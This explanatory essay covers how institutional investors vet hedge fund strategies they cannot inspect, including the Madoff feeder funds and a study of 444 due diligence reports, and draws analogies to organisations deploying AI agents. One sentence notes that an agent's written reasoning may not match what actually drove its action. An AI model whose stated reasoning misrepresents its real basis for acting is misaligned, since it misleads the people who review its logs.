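# How investors vet trading strategies they cannot inspect, and what that suggests for AI agents

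## Allocators, opaque strategies and the three ways of checking them

An allocator is an institution that gives money to outside managers to invest. Allocators include pension funds, university endowments, foundations, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment pools), private banks, family offices (which manage large private fortunes) and funds of funds (which pool investors' money and spread it across funds run by others). The investors that belong to the Standards Board for Alternative Investments (SBAI), an industry standard-setter, together manage more than $7 trillion, according to SBAI's *Operational Due Diligence Practices Survey* (2024).

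Some of that money goes to hedge funds, which are private funds open mainly to institutions and wealthy people. They may borrow to invest, and they may sell short, which means betting that a price will fall. In a quantitative hedge fund, computers choose trades using models that the manager's researchers built, and the manager rarely shows those models to investors. The allocator has to decide whether to invest tens of millions of dollars without seeing them. For decades allocators have decided by checking the firm that runs the strategy, regular reports on the strategy's risks, and its results so far.

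Organisations that use AI agents face a similar decision. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps with limited human direction, and whoever gives it authority usually cannot tell what it will do by inspecting the system. How useful the allocators' practice is to these organisations depends partly on why the agent is opaque.

### Why allocators delegate and managers keep quiet

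Allocators delegate partly because they have too few staff to build trading firms of their own. Maritime Super, an Australian pension fund, hands all its investing to outside managers and keeps fewer than forty of them under review. Its general manager of investments, Grant Harslett, estimated that checking those firms' operations took about half of one employee's time internally, with outside specialists gathering most of the information. He was speaking in *Operational Due Diligence from an allocators view point*, a roundtable from about 2019 put together by the Australian branch of the Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), the hedge fund industry's trade body.

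The other reason is diversification. Cliffwater, the consultant to Rhode Island's state pension fund, wrote in its *Hedge Fund Portfolio Review* (2014) that the pension fund's hedge funds were meant to earn a steady return that does not rise and fall with the stock market. They have sometimes done so. In 2022, the pension fund's hedge fund portfolio gained 9.8%, while long-dated US government bonds lost 29.3% and an index of funds of hedge funds lost 5.3%, according to Meketa's *ERSRI Hedge Fund Strategy Session* (2026).

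Managers keep their models secret because others can copy a disclosed edge until it is no longer profitable. Suppose a manager has noticed that a share tends to recover from $10.00 to $10.05 by the next day after a certain pattern of selling. Buying at $10.00 earns half a per cent before costs. If ten other firms learn of the pattern, they will buy sooner and push the price to $10.04 before the first manager can trade. The share still recovers to $10.05, but the manager's gain falls to a tenth of a per cent, which is less than many traders pay in costs. The other firms need only a description of the pattern to do this, not the manager's code.

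So managers limit what they tell even their own investors. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Issues Risk Alert on Alternatives Due Diligence* (2014) summarises an alert in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted this reluctance after examining how investment advisers choose hedge funds and similar products. The public is told even less. When Rhode Island's treasury released Cliffwater's reports on its hedge funds, it blacked out examples of one fund's trades and, as GoLocalProv's *Hedge Fund Reports Censored* pointed out, details of the key staff at Winton, a London firm that trades by computer model. Secrecy that starts for a good commercial reason tends to spread to information that reason doesn't cover, such as these staff details, which seem unlikely to reveal a trading rule.

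### Secret strategies and inscrutable ones

A strategy can be opaque in two ways. It may be secret, meaning that somebody understands it but will not explain it, or inscrutable, meaning that even its makers do not fully understand why it does what it does.

Which questions are worth asking depends on whether a strategy is secret or inscrutable. An allocator facing a secret strategy can negotiate to see it, send in an expert under a confidentiality agreement, or question the manager and judge whether the answers are consistent. Someone knows the correct answers, and the danger is that the manager lies. With an inscrutable strategy, the manager may answer honestly and still be wrong, and full disclosure would give the allocator a very large file of numbers that doesn't explain how the strategy works.

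Traditional rule-based trading is opaque to investors mainly because it is secret. People wrote the rules, and an employee with access can trace any trade back to the rule that produced it, although this becomes laborious when a firm runs hundreds of interacting rules. Machine-learning funds are also partly inscrutable, because an algorithm derives the trading rule from data. The researchers know what data they used, how they trained the model and which tests it passed, but they may be unable to explain why it bought a particular share on a particular day. They also keep what they do know secret, so investors face both kinds of opacity.

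AI agents are at the opaque end of the range. The developer, the company that trains the model, cannot fully explain how the model reaches its choices. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to work and gives it authority, has the same problem and usually faces secrecy as well, because most developers of the strongest models do not publish them. Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, which removes the secrecy but does not make the models easier to understand. A deployer does have one advantage over a hedge fund investor, because an agent can leave a log of its actions, often with written reasoning, that a reviewer can read line by line. However, the written reasoning may not match what drove the action.

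### One allocation, from first meeting to redemption

Rhode Island's files document part of a real case. D.E. Shaw is a quantitative manager that David E. Shaw founded in 1988 to do statistical arbitrage, which uses computers to look for small, recurring mispricings between related securities. Cliffwater's *Hedge Fund Investment Due Diligence Report* (2011) recommended D.E. Shaw's Composite Fund. Cliffwater's *Hedge Fund Portfolio Review* for August 2015 shows that the state pension fund had $86 million in it, a little over 1% of the pension fund's assets.

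The steps leading to such a recommendation vary only moderately between institutions. At RSIC, which invests South Carolina's public pension money, a deal team first presents the opportunity to the chief investment officer and an internal committee. If the committee lets it proceed, the papers go to a quantitative group, the lawyers and an operational due diligence team, which checks the firm around the strategy (custody, pricing, audit, controls, people), not the strategy itself.

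Early in the vetting, the manager fills in a questionnaire. AIMA introduced the standard one, with around 100 questions, in 1997. Hedgeweek reports that AIMA wrote it mostly for managed futures funds, many of which trade by rule, so from the start it had to work for managers who would not describe their models. AIMA now publishes the questionnaire in modules. Core modules cover an overview of the firm, its governance, and its operations and risk management. The manager adds a module for the type of strategy and another for the product, which might be an open-end fund, a closed-end fund or a managed account. AIMA's *Transitioning from the March 2025 Edition to the Final 2025 Edition* lists a module called "Models and Systematic Trading", which AIMA tells any manager that trades by model to use.

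AIMA released a trial version of the current edition in March 2025 and the final text at the end of that year. A decision tree of three to five short questions now leads each manager to the right template. AIMA (2025) added more than 100 questions across the modules, including some on private markets, but cut enough others that most managers face a shorter form than the previous one. It also revised the questions on borrowing, liquidity, outsourcing and how managers present their performance. Since 2017, many answers have been given as ticked boxes, drop-down choices and tables. According to the manual to the 2019 edition, AIMA's *Illustrative Questionnaire for the Due Diligence of Investment Managers*, each field has its own tag so that an investor can load the replies of fifty managers into one database and compare them.

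All of these answers come from the manager. AIMA's own *Due Diligence Questionnaires* describes the form as an early step, useful for finding topics to question further and for cross-checking other sources. Most allocators do not rely on it alone. In SBAI's survey of 44 institutions, 59% wrote their own questionnaire, 14% used a common industry template and 18% worked from what the manager supplied.

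A review at Willis Towers Watson, a consultancy with eleven people doing this work, takes six to eight weeks. The team reads the documents and visits the manager's office, where it asks the operations staff how a trade moves through the firm, how the firm values its holdings and who can move cash. While there, it also looks at the systems and at any policies the manager would not send electronically. It checks references with the fund's main service providers and pays outside firms to investigate the backgrounds of the key people. Castle Hall, a specialist in such reviews, says it spends 50 to 100 hours on each manager. It likes to search court records and the press early, because a string of disciplinary cases can rule out a manager before anyone travels.

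Some investors fall short of this. SBAI found that 60% of institutions visit a new manager in person or send a consultant, while 7% make only a video visit and another 7% make no visit. Commonwealth Superannuation Corporation, which manages Australian public servants' pensions, may visit as late as 18 months after investing, because most of its managers are overseas. Cliffwater's *Hedge Fund Operations Due Diligence Report* (2011) on Winton lists the location of the review as "Conference Call".

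#### The operational veto

At some institutions the operational team can veto an investment. Investors expect to be paid for bearing investment risk, but not for the risk that a manager steals the money or misprices the portfolio, which is why Harslett described operational risk as having "no reward/upside". On that view, a high expected return does not justify weak controls, and it makes sense to give the decision to people who are not tempted by the return. According to Hedgeweek's *Chapter 1 Investor ODD Key Considerations*, managers are rarely vetoed for a single fault and more often for failing several controls together, although a fund without an outside administrator and a legitimate auditor will not get as far as a review.

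Estimates of how many teams have a veto vary widely. Chief Investment Officer's *Outsourced Due Diligence Teams Gaining Ground…and Power* (2013) reported a Deutsche Bank poll of 68 institutions in which 70% of external operational teams had an explicit veto. In SBAI's 2024 survey, only 32% of institutions with a dedicated team gave that team a formal veto, and another 15% described an "effective" one. Differences between the samples may explain much of the gap. Deutsche Bank polled hedge fund investors about external teams, while some of SBAI's respondents let their teams veto hedge funds but only advise on private assets.

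Of the teams with a formal veto, 73% said they used it rarely or at most once a year. SBAI thinks this reflects either good screening at earlier stages or a preference for settling problems by discussion. But its own figures suggest that pressure and lack of time may also play a part. Just under a quarter of respondents, about ten people, had felt pressure to approve a manager despite the risks they had found, and 41% said they did not always have enough time for a review. Some told SBAI that colleagues had overlooked their warnings, especially after deciding to invest. This could happen where investment staff back a manager before the operational team starts its review, as in South Carolina's sequence.

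#### Terms, monitoring and exit

Lawyers negotiate the fund's terms alongside the other reviews. The term that matters most later on is redemption, an investor's withdrawal of money from the fund. D.E. Shaw's Composite Fund allowed redemptions every quarter, subject to one of two limits, or "gates", that can stop an allocator who spots trouble from withdrawing everything at once. A fund-level gate of 8.33% caps the fund's total payout in a quarter. An investor-level gate of 12.5% caps what any one investor can take, and if the cap applies to the original holding, a complete exit takes eight quarters, or two years.

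Investors sometimes give up part of this right in exchange for lower fees. Partner Fund Management, a San Francisco stock-picking firm that Rhode Island also hired, charged 2% of assets and 20% of profits a year in one class of its fund, and 1.5% and 17.5% to clients who accepted longer lock-ups. An allocator can instead insist on a separately managed account, which the investor owns and can see into, and where the manager can trade but not withdraw money. According to JD Supra's *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert*, the SEC's alert lists such accounts first among practices that increase transparency. The investor can see every trade in the account, but not why the model made it.

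Allocators keep reviewing managers after investing, but less intensively. Willis Towers Watson reviews hedge funds every year and ordinary stock and bond funds every two years, while Telstra Super, another Australian pension fund, reviews every manager at least once every three years. Castle Hall checks regulatory filings daily and looks for changes that coincide. A new auditor means little on its own, but a new auditor, a new finance chief and a growing share of hard-to-sell assets in the same year would justify a fresh review.

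In 2016 Rhode Island decided to cut its hedge fund holdings by more than $500 million over two years, mainly because of their performance, according to its treasurer. D.E. Shaw was the best performer in the portfolio, with a three-year gain of close to 14% a year, and Institutional Investor's *The Funds Dragging Down Rhode Island’s Hedge Fund Portfolio* said the state would probably keep it. Progressive Charlestown's *More than half a billion withdrawn while pension fund returns grow* (2017) included the treasurer's list of seven managers from which the state had withdrawn money, which named Partner Fund Management but not D.E. Shaw.

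### What each check can reveal

**Operations.** Alex Wise of Castle Hall says this check comes down to four questions: whether the assets exist, whether they are worth what the manager claims, whether anyone could steal the cash, and whether anyone has a conflict of interest. An allocator can answer most of them without knowing anything about the trading model, so the check works equally well whether the strategy is secret or inscrutable. It depends on outsiders who have their own records and no reason to make the manager look good.

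| Provider | What it does | What it can confirm independently | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Calculates the fund's value and keeps its investor records | The fund's value, and each investor's share of it | Whether a price is right, if the manager supplied it |
| Custodian | Holds the fund's assets | That the assets exist and belong to the fund | What hard-to-sell assets would fetch |
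| Auditor | Examines the annual accounts | That the accounts fairly match the evidence at year end | What happens between audits |
| Prime broker | Lends the fund cash and securities, and clears its trades | The positions and debts the fund has with that broker | Positions at other brokers |

These confirmations are useful only if the firms are independent of the manager and the allocator actually contacts them. Bernard Madoff's firm served as its own custodian, so nobody outside it was in a position to notice that the assets it reported to clients did not exist.

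The operational check has recently begun to cover controls over the model. Bobby Pometkov of Commonwealth Superannuation Corporation said in the AIMA roundtable that his team now looks at who validates changes to a fund's model parameters. Reviewers can ask who may change a model and who must approve the change without understanding the model itself. Cambridge Associates' *Artificial Intelligence Usage Governance and Compliance* (2026) extends such questions to the AI tools that managers use, with three unnamed hedge funds as examples. One lets staff use AI tools only through a central system, after they have been trained and legal, compliance and IT staff have approved the tool. Another keeps an audit trail of employees' prompts. The third lets employees use personal ChatGPT and Gemini accounts in the investment process and has no policy, no logs and nothing to stop anyone pasting in confidential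 data. An outsider can quickly identify these differences without learning whether any of the firms' models is good.

A **risk report** is a regular statement to investors of a fund's exposures, borrowing and estimated losses under stress. An allocator reads it to learn what the fund could lose. Cliffwater's *Hedge Fund Investment Due Diligence Report* (2011) on Partner Fund Management contains figures of this kind. At the end of October 2011, the fund's gross equity exposure (its bets on rising and falling shares added together) was 84% of its value. Its net exposure (bets on rising shares minus bets on falling ones) was 20%. The fund therefore owned shares worth 52% of its value and had sold short shares worth 32%.

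If every share fell by a fifth, such a fund would lose about 4% (a loss of 10.4% on the shares it owned, less a gain of 6.4% on those it had shorted). If the shorted shares fell by only a tenth, the loss would be 7.2%. The two estimates use the same positions and differ only in the assumption about how prices move together, which the manager often chooses. The manager often writes the report too, and at Allianz's Structured Alpha funds the managers altered risk reports before investors saw them. The SEC's alert accordingly mentions reports from administrators and from risk aggregators, firms that collect position data from many funds and calculate the exposures themselves.

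**Track record.** The track record is the history of results actually achieved with real money. It differs from a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have performed on past data, which costs nothing to run again with more flattering settings. Allocators most often condense a record into the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ volatility

The risk-free rate is what short-term government debt pays, and volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. If the risk-free rate is 3%, a fund that returns 8% a year with volatility of 5% has a ratio of (8 − 3) ÷ 5, or 1.0. A fund that returns 13% with volatility of 20% has a ratio of (13 − 3) ÷ 20, or 0.5. The second fund earned more, but an allocator may well prefer the first, because borrowing at the risk-free rate to double the stake in it would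 give the same 13% return with volatility of only 10%.

In 2011, Cliffwater reported that Partner Fund Management had returned 9.80% a year over seven years, with volatility of 7.39% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.95. It found no material departure from good operational practice and recommended the fund. Rhode Island left the fund within six years. That could have happened even if all the 2011 figures were correct, because a record covers only the markets in which the strategy has traded so far. When a manager keeps revising its model, part of the record also comes from versions that are no longer in use.

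## Madoff's feeder funds: checking the firm without seeing the strategy

Bernard Madoff owned a New York brokerage that was one of the largest dealers in Nasdaq shares, and he had once chaired Nasdaq. The firm also managed clients' money, which few people on Wall Street knew. In December 2008, when he could not meet his clients' requests for withdrawals, Madoff confessed to his family that the money management business was a lie. He had been paying old investors with money from new ones, which is called a Ponzi scheme. *There Was No Money Machine That Could Pay These Returns* (McElhaney, 2021) reports that prosecutors estimated the losses at $64.8 billion for more than 15,400 investors, including the profits shown on their statements.

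Some professional investors had looked at Madoff and stayed away. They did so without seeing his trading rules.

### The claimed strategy

Madoff called his strategy split-strike conversion. Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, quote the description that Fairfield Sentry, a fund that invested billions of dollars with him, gave its clients. Madoff would buy a basket of shares that moved closely with the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. He would sell call options on the index, which oblige the seller to pay if the index rises above a set level. He would use the proceeds to buy put options, which pay their owner if the index falls below a set level. The calls and the puts would each cover about the full value of the shares.

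Suppose an investor holds a basket of shares worth $100, has sold calls at 105 and has bought puts at 95, ignoring dividends and the prices of the options. If the index rises 12%, the shares gain $12 and the calls cost $7, which leaves a gain of $5. If the index falls 12%, the shares lose $12 and the puts pay $7, which leaves a loss of $5. But if the index falls 3%, neither option pays anything and the investor loses $3. The strategy limits large losses but not small ones, so anyone who really ran it would lose money in many of the months when the market dipped.

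Traders knew this technique well, but Madoff kept secret how he chose his shares and timed his trades. In an interview for Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001), he credited a proprietary "black box" that his staff could override.

### One firm in three roles

Most of the money reached Madoff through feeder funds, which collect clients' money and pass it to another manager. The feeders kept all the performance fees, while Madoff said he was content with commissions on the trades. He was then managing $6 billion to $7 billion and reporting returns of about 15% a year, so a normal 20% share of profits would have brought him roughly $200 million annually. Sceptics asked why he would give that up. Jim Vos of the consultancy Aksia told McElhaney that the feeders had almost no costs and could pay large rebates to the private banks that sent them clients.

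Madoff's firm chose the trades, executed them and held the assets, so an allocator could not compare its records with those of an outside broker or custodian. Harry Markopolos, a portfolio manager at a competing firm, gave an example in his March 2001 submission to the SEC, which he had heard second-hand and labelled hearsay. To verify performance, an investor had arranged for brokerage statements to go directly to its own custodian bank. But Madoff's brokerage wrote the statements, so the bank was still receiving only Madoff's figures.

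### Aksia's investigation in 2007

Aksia began to look at Madoff in 2007 because several of its clients already owned feeder funds. One of its tests was a capacity test, which compares the money supposedly invested in a strategy with the amount its market can absorb. Aksia estimated that the feeders had $13 billion with Madoff in total, and the strategy needed calls and puts on a similar scale. The market in S&P 100 options looked too small to supply them. The test requires a description of the strategy, an estimate of the assets and some public trading figures.

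The returns could also have come from elsewhere in the firm, so Vos and his team met several former Madoff traders in person and asked about the brokerage's trading on its own account. The traders described a barely profitable business with a balance sheet far too small to pay the feeders' returns. They also said the family members who worked there were secretive.

Madoff found out and called Vos to complain. He talked for nearly an hour about backup electricity, trades from the 1980s and other things, until a colleague of Vos held up a note that read "Ask him about the financials." Madoff eventually agreed to send a balance sheet. Although the two offices were close together, it came by post, printed on stiff black paper with gold lettering.

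Aksia then hired a private investigator to look into the auditor, Friehling and Horowitz. The investigator watched its office north of New York City for three weeks and found one active accountant, who hung up when Aksia called posing as a prospective client. The other partner was 78 and lived in Florida. The only other employee was a secretary, and the office measured 13 feet by 18, according to a letter from Aksia quoted in *Mets Owner Among Hedge Fund Fraud Victims* (Esposito, 2008). Aksia told clients it strongly suspected that the fund was "for all practical purposes not audited".

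Aksia's August 2007 report set out four scenarios, ranging from an entirely honest business to a fraud. In the fraud scenario, the mailed trade confirmations, the sham auditor, the secrecy and the relatives in key positions all served to keep the feeders invested. Aksia also raised an objection to this scenario, asking "How could anyone fool so many people for such a long time", presumably including the regulators.

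Aksia advised clients against the feeders without having proved fraud. An allocator that cannot establish whether the assets exist has reason enough to decline, even if an honest explanation remains possible. Taken separately, each finding had one. Madoff might have been unwilling to spend much on auditors, for example, or might have misdescribed his options to mislead competitors. It was harder to find one honest explanation for all the findings. Vos later said in *Aksia's Jim Vos* (Donde, 2010) that no single technique works most of the time, which is why his operational reviewers sit beside the analysts who study strategies.

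The investigation is famous because Madoff turned out to be a fraud. People rarely write about consultants who warn clients away from honest managers on similar grounds, so the case cannot show how often such suspicions are right.

### Testing the returns

Markopolos began studying Madoff's strategy in about 1999, when his employer asked him to copy it. The SEC received versions of his analysis in 2000, 2001 and 2005.

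Markopolos's capacity test used exchange data for 2 May 2000. Investors then held 102,745 S&P 100 call contracts, each covering 100 times the index, which stood at 776.75, so all the calls in the market covered about $8 billion. Madoff would have needed more than a third of them to hedge $3 billion of shares, and almost nine-tenths to hedge $7 billion. Markopolos thought other traders would have noticed anyone that large and traded against them.

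Madoff claimed to trade options almost entirely over the counter, in private contracts with banks, so the trades would not appear in exchange figures. But those trades still needed counterparties. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC inspector general's account of the agency's failure, describes internal emails from another investment firm that had money with Madoff. In one, someone at the firm went through the options trades step by step and concluded that the exchange was too small and that no private counterparty could plausibly have taken trades of that size. Several other firms declined to invest partly because they could find no sign of anyone trading options with him.

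The returns were as strange as the volume. Madoff reported losses in three of 87 months, while the S&P 500 fell in 26. In August 1998, the index lost 14.58% and he reported a gain of 0.30%.

After the collapse, Bernard and Boyle tested the returns more formally by simulating a simple version of the strategy from December 1990 to October 2008 and comparing it with the returns Fairfield Sentry had reported. Their simulation used options with strike prices 5% above and below the index, renewed each month.

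| | Average annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% | 2.47 |
| Simulated strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% | 0.66 |
| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% | About 0.36 |

The average return was therefore believable, but the reported volatility was less than a quarter of what the strategy produced in simulation. The simulation also overstates the strategy's return, because it prices calls and puts at the same expected volatility. In real markets, index puts cost relatively more because many investors want protection against a crash. When Bernard and Boyle corrected for this, the strategy's return fell by about five percentage points a year, leaving only about two points over Treasury bills.

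They also used a standard option-pricing model to calculate limits on the strategy's results. Under plausible assumptions (an index that returns 10% a year with 20% volatility, and a risk-free rate of 4%), the Sharpe ratio could not exceed about 0.31. The strategy's correlation with the index could not fall below about 0.73 when the two options were set equally far from the index, where a correlation of 1 would mean they moved in perfect step. Madoff's reported correlation was about 0.3.

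These calculations rule out Madoff having earned his reported returns by following the strategy mechanically. They do not quite rule out extraordinary timing or stock selection, both of which he claimed. Bernard and Boyle cite another group's estimate that his stock-picking would have had to add 8.5% a year, before allowing for the true cost of the puts. They point out that someone that good at picking stocks would not need to buy so much protection.

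Markopolos also became more certain over time. In 2001 he wrote to the SEC that he had "no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions", and he allowed that the returns might be real but come from some other process. In his *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (2009), he told Congress that within four hours he had proved mathematically that Madoff was a fraud. The 2001 wording better describes the evidence, because the numbers showed that the stated strategy had not produced the stated returns but did not show what had produced them.

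### What Fairfield Greenwich did

Fairfield Greenwich Group ran Fairfield Sentry and several related funds. The trustee recovering money for Madoff's victims is suing the group's companies and former partners. His lawyers hired Amy Hirsch, a due diligence consultant, as an expert witness, so her reports are one side's evidence. By her own account, she had advised clients to withdraw from two funds that had money with Madoff, in 1995 and 2003.

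*Initial Expert Report of Amy B. Hirsch* (Hirsch, 2026) states that the funds put about $4.7 billion with Madoff, and that Fairfield Greenwich earned more than $800 million in fees from Fairfield Sentry between 2002 and 2008. The group advertised a sophisticated process for vetting and monitoring managers. Yet Hirsch found that its own files recorded trades that could not have happened, including purchases and sales at prices outside the market's trading range. One trade appeared as a purchase on the customer statement and as a sale on the trade confirmation. She says the first direct evidence that no trading was taking place appeared in 1997 or earlier.

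Hirsch also quotes the notebooks of Amit Vijayvergiya, Fairfield's head of risk management, who wrote in 2006 that the "big concern" was operational risk and fraud. A later entry listed the possibility that Madoff was "fraudulent (tickets etc?)". Neil Chelo, who worked with Markopolos, interviewed Vijayvergiya for 45 minutes in August 2007. Markopolos testified that Vijayvergiya's answers were unsatisfactory and that Fairfield was not asking the questions one would expect from a firm with more than $7 billion at stake.

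The defence's expert, Cameron Funkhouser, argues that Fairfield's conduct fits a sincere belief that Madoff was trading. *Rebuttal Expert Report of Amy B. Hirsch* (Hirsch, 2026) summarises his case in order to rebut it. Funkhouser argues that Fairfield would have had little reason to monitor Madoff, as it did, if it knew he wasn't trading. He also points out that Fairfield's principals invested their own money, that Madoff had an excellent reputation and paid withdrawals when asked, and that PwC, a large accounting firm, carried out audits. He adds that agencies that investigated the fraud thoroughly never brought an enforcement action against the defendants.

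Hirsch replies that Fairfield needed visible monitoring to attract institutional clients, and that the partners' investments were small compared with their fees. PwC audited Fairfield's funds but never Madoff's firm. Hirsch considers the payment of withdrawals irrelevant, since every fund is expected to pay them and a Ponzi scheme also does so until the money runs out.

The two experts disagree mainly about what Fairfield knew, and the notebooks do not settle that. Writing down fraud as a risk is part of a risk manager's job. The impossible trades are more damaging, because anyone could have found them by comparing the statements with published prices. Fairfield's clients were equally exposed whether it failed to make that comparison or made it and ignored what it found. They relied on a check by a firm whose income depended on the outcome. The Madoff trustee makes a similar allegation against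 another feeder manager, Tremont, whose investors lost more than $2 billion.

### Why investors stayed

Steady returns could outweigh a failed check, even for an investor who had carried out the check. Vos told McElhaney that clients earning 12% a year did not want to hear that they should leave. Markopolos heard of a London fund of funds that asked to send in a team from a major accounting firm. Madoff refused, saying that for secrecy only his brother could audit performance. The fund invested more than $200 million anyway.

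Others took comfort from the regulators. Kotz found that when potential clients hesitated, Madoff told them the SEC had examined his operations. It had, but the examiners never verified his trading with an independent party, despite six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. In emails about Markopolos's 2005 submission, SEC staff (Lamore, Nee and colleagues, 2005) agreed that a Ponzi scheme was unlikely. Lamore wrote that the informant lacked their "detailed understanding" of Madoff's business, but much of that understanding came from Madoff. Investors who relied on the SEC were therefore relying indirectly on him. Aksia also counted the regulators' apparent satisfaction as a point against its own fraud scenario.

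Many experienced investors did not believe the official description of Madoff's strategy. They thought he had a real edge and was hiding it behind a dull story about options. They usually suspected his brokerage, which could see customers' orders before they reached the market, and some feeder investors told Markopolos that the returns came from there. In its worst form, the theory meant that Madoff was front-running, or illegally trading ahead of his own customers.

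Investors who believed Madoff had a hidden edge were very hard to persuade that anything was wrong. They took evidence that the options trades were impossible as confirmation that his real method was something else. Managers do have good reasons for secrecy, so his refusal to explain looked normal.

Markopolos also thought Madoff might be front-running until 2002, when he met 14 French and Swiss private banks and funds of funds. All of them boasted that Madoff had closed to new investors but would still take their money. A front-runner can profit only from the orders his customers place, so extra capital would dilute his returns and raise the risk of detection, whereas a Ponzi operator always needs more. Madoff's willingness to take new money therefore pointed Markopolos to a Ponzi scheme, though he had learned nothing more about how Madoff traded.

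### Records outside the firm

Investors had a more direct way to check whether a hidden strategy existed. Even a secret strategy has to buy securities, and those purchases leave records with other firms. Markopolos described one such check to the SEC in 2008, in an email headed *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*. He had heard that a manager at a fund of funds asked Madoff for trade tickets, compared them with the public record of options trades, found that none matched, and withdrew his money.

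The SEC could have checked Madoff's reported holdings against those at the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the central record of share ownership for American securities firms. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that a statement for one feeder's account showed $2.5 billion of S&P 100 shares on 31 January 2005, but the depository's records showed that Madoff held less than $18 million of them, under 1% of what that single client supposedly owned. SEC staff did approach outsiders twice. A firm that Madoff said cleared his trades reported no activity in the account for the period in question, and the brokers' self-regulatory body reported no options positions on the date the staff asked about, but nobody followed up either reply.

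Allocators had no power to demand such records, but they could refuse to invest unless an independent custodian held the assets and confirmed them directly. Separating custody from management would have exposed Madoff whatever his strategy was. *Madoff fraud puts focus on fund due diligence* reported that investors who stayed out later cited the lack of independent oversight as one of their warning signs.

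A manager can pass these tests and still be a poor choice. Gateway, a mutual fund with a similar strategy, traded publicly and had believable results. It earned about 10% a year from 1993 to 1999, when the S&P 500 earned about twice as much. An outside custodian could have confirmed that Gateway owned its shares, and a capacity test could have confirmed that the options market was large enough for its trades. An allocator would still have had to decide whether steadier returns were worth earning less, and whether they would stay steady.

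## What 444 due diligence reports found and how investors responded

Researchers need reports on ordinary managers as well as on Madoff to find out how often a check on the firm turns up trouble and whether that trouble predicts anything. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (2009), in *Trust and Delegation*, studied 444 reports from HedgeFundDueDiligence.com, a company that investigates hedge funds. The reports date from 2003 to 2008 and cover funds from 403 advisers. Most clients were funds of hedge funds, and the rest included investment banks and family offices. A typical report was 100 to 200 pages long and cost about $12,500.

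### Comparing the manager's answers with other records

The investigators began with the manager's own account. They read the offering document and marketing material, interviewed the manager on site, and had the manager sign a form with yes-or-no questions about past legal and regulatory trouble. They then asked the fund's outside administrator for its own figures for assets and performance, and asked it how the fund priced its holdings and who had to sign before cash could leave the fund. They also researched the backgrounds of the firm and its key staff, and compared the lawsuits and regulatory actions they found with the manager's answers on the form.

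Auditors were the least helpful. Some would not confirm that a fund was their client, even with the manager's permission, so the investigators could not tell whether the fund's audit was authentic.

| What the investigators found | Share of funds |
|---|---|
| A past lawsuit or regulatory problem | 41% |
| The manager misrepresented that history, or a personal background | 21% |
| The manager said something in an interview that documents contradicted | 21% |
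| Reported assets conflicted with another source, or nobody could verify them | 19% |
| The fund and its administrator described payment controls differently | 16% |
| Reported performance conflicted with another source, or nobody could verify it | 14% |
| The fund or its administrator refused to answer a question | 14% |
| Any misrepresentation or verification problem | 42% |

The 42% counts a manager who hid a lawsuit in the same way as a fund whose administrator would not confirm its assets, so it does not measure how often managers lied. The answers on the signed form are more informative. About 9% of managers disclosed no past problems when they had some, another 6% disclosed only some of them, and 23% disclosed everything. So among managers with something to disclose, about two in five left out some or all of it, on a form they knew the investigators would check. Some may have forgotten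 or misunderstood the question. Managers' memories were poor in the interviews, where one overstated the firm's assets by more than $300 million.

Past returns did not reveal these problems. Funds with a legal or regulatory history had earned an average of 1.70% a month before the report, and funds without one had earned 1.65%. The two groups differed more in how they ran their operations. Of the funds with a clean history, 70% used one of the four largest accounting firms, compared with 52% of those with past problems. Outsiders did all the pricing for 72% of the clean funds and 54% of the others.

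Brown and colleagues think the auditor matters partly because large accounting firms investigate prospective clients before accepting them. If so, investors can infer that a fund with a large auditor passed a private investigation. A fund with an obscure auditor, such as Madoff's, may have failed one or avoided it.

### A score for operational risk

Brown and colleagues then condensed the reports into a single number for each fund, starting from two lists. The first, drawn from commercial hedge fund databases, covered traits that earlier research had linked to fund closures, such as past returns, volatility, size, age, fees, borrowing and withdrawal terms. The second came from the reports and covered misstatements, the quality of payment controls, who audited the fund, who priced its holdings, and whether it did its own daily accounting.

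A statistical method, canonical correlation, set the weights for the items on both lists so that the two weighted totals would rise and fall together as closely as possible. The operational risk score is the weighted total of the report findings. A high score therefore means the reports contain the combination of findings that best tracks the traits of funds likely to fail.

The two totals were moderately correlated, at 0.48, so they shared a little under a quarter of their variation. The Big Four auditor had the largest coefficient, at −0.90, followed by internal accounting at 0.42, outside pricing at −0.39 and misstatements at 0.23. Much of the score therefore depends on the auditor's name, which an investor can often learn without buying a report.

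Funds with higher scores were more likely to close. In the study's model, each extra point was associated with a closure rate about 40% higher, though the estimate was barely statistically significant. This increase was largest for funds that had reported very steady returns and shrank as volatility rose. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 roughly doubled the closure rate. Some funds counted as closed had only stopped reporting to a database, which a healthy fund may do when it no longer wants new money.

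The link between the score and steady returns helps allocators interpret low volatility. Low volatility raises a fund's Sharpe ratio and usually counts in its favour, but in a fund with weak controls it may mean that the manager is smoothing the reported returns. This is easy for managers who price their own hard-to-sell assets.

Higher scores also went with weaker performance after the report. Performance here means the appraisal ratio, which is the part of a fund's return that common market factors cannot explain, divided by the volatility of that part. Across 317 funds, the coefficient on the score was negative and about seven times its standard error, which is much stronger evidence than for closures. It is hard to say how much worse a typical high-scoring fund did, because the model also lets the effect vary with past volatility. The journal version of *Trust and delegation* (Brown,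 Goetzmann and colleagues, 2012) again found that operational risk made later poor performance and disappearance more likely.

### What investors did with their money

Clients ordered reports almost exactly when a fund's monthly returns and inflows were at their highest. Both peaked shortly before the date of the report, which took four to eight weeks to complete. Clients were more likely to investigate larger funds and funds with better past returns. They were also more likely to investigate funds without a Big Four auditor, which suggests that some clients ordered a report because something already worried them.

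Brown and colleagues followed 247 funds for twelve months after their reports. Investors put more money into the funds with the best past returns, and a high risk score had no detectable effect on inflows or on how strongly investors favored high returns.

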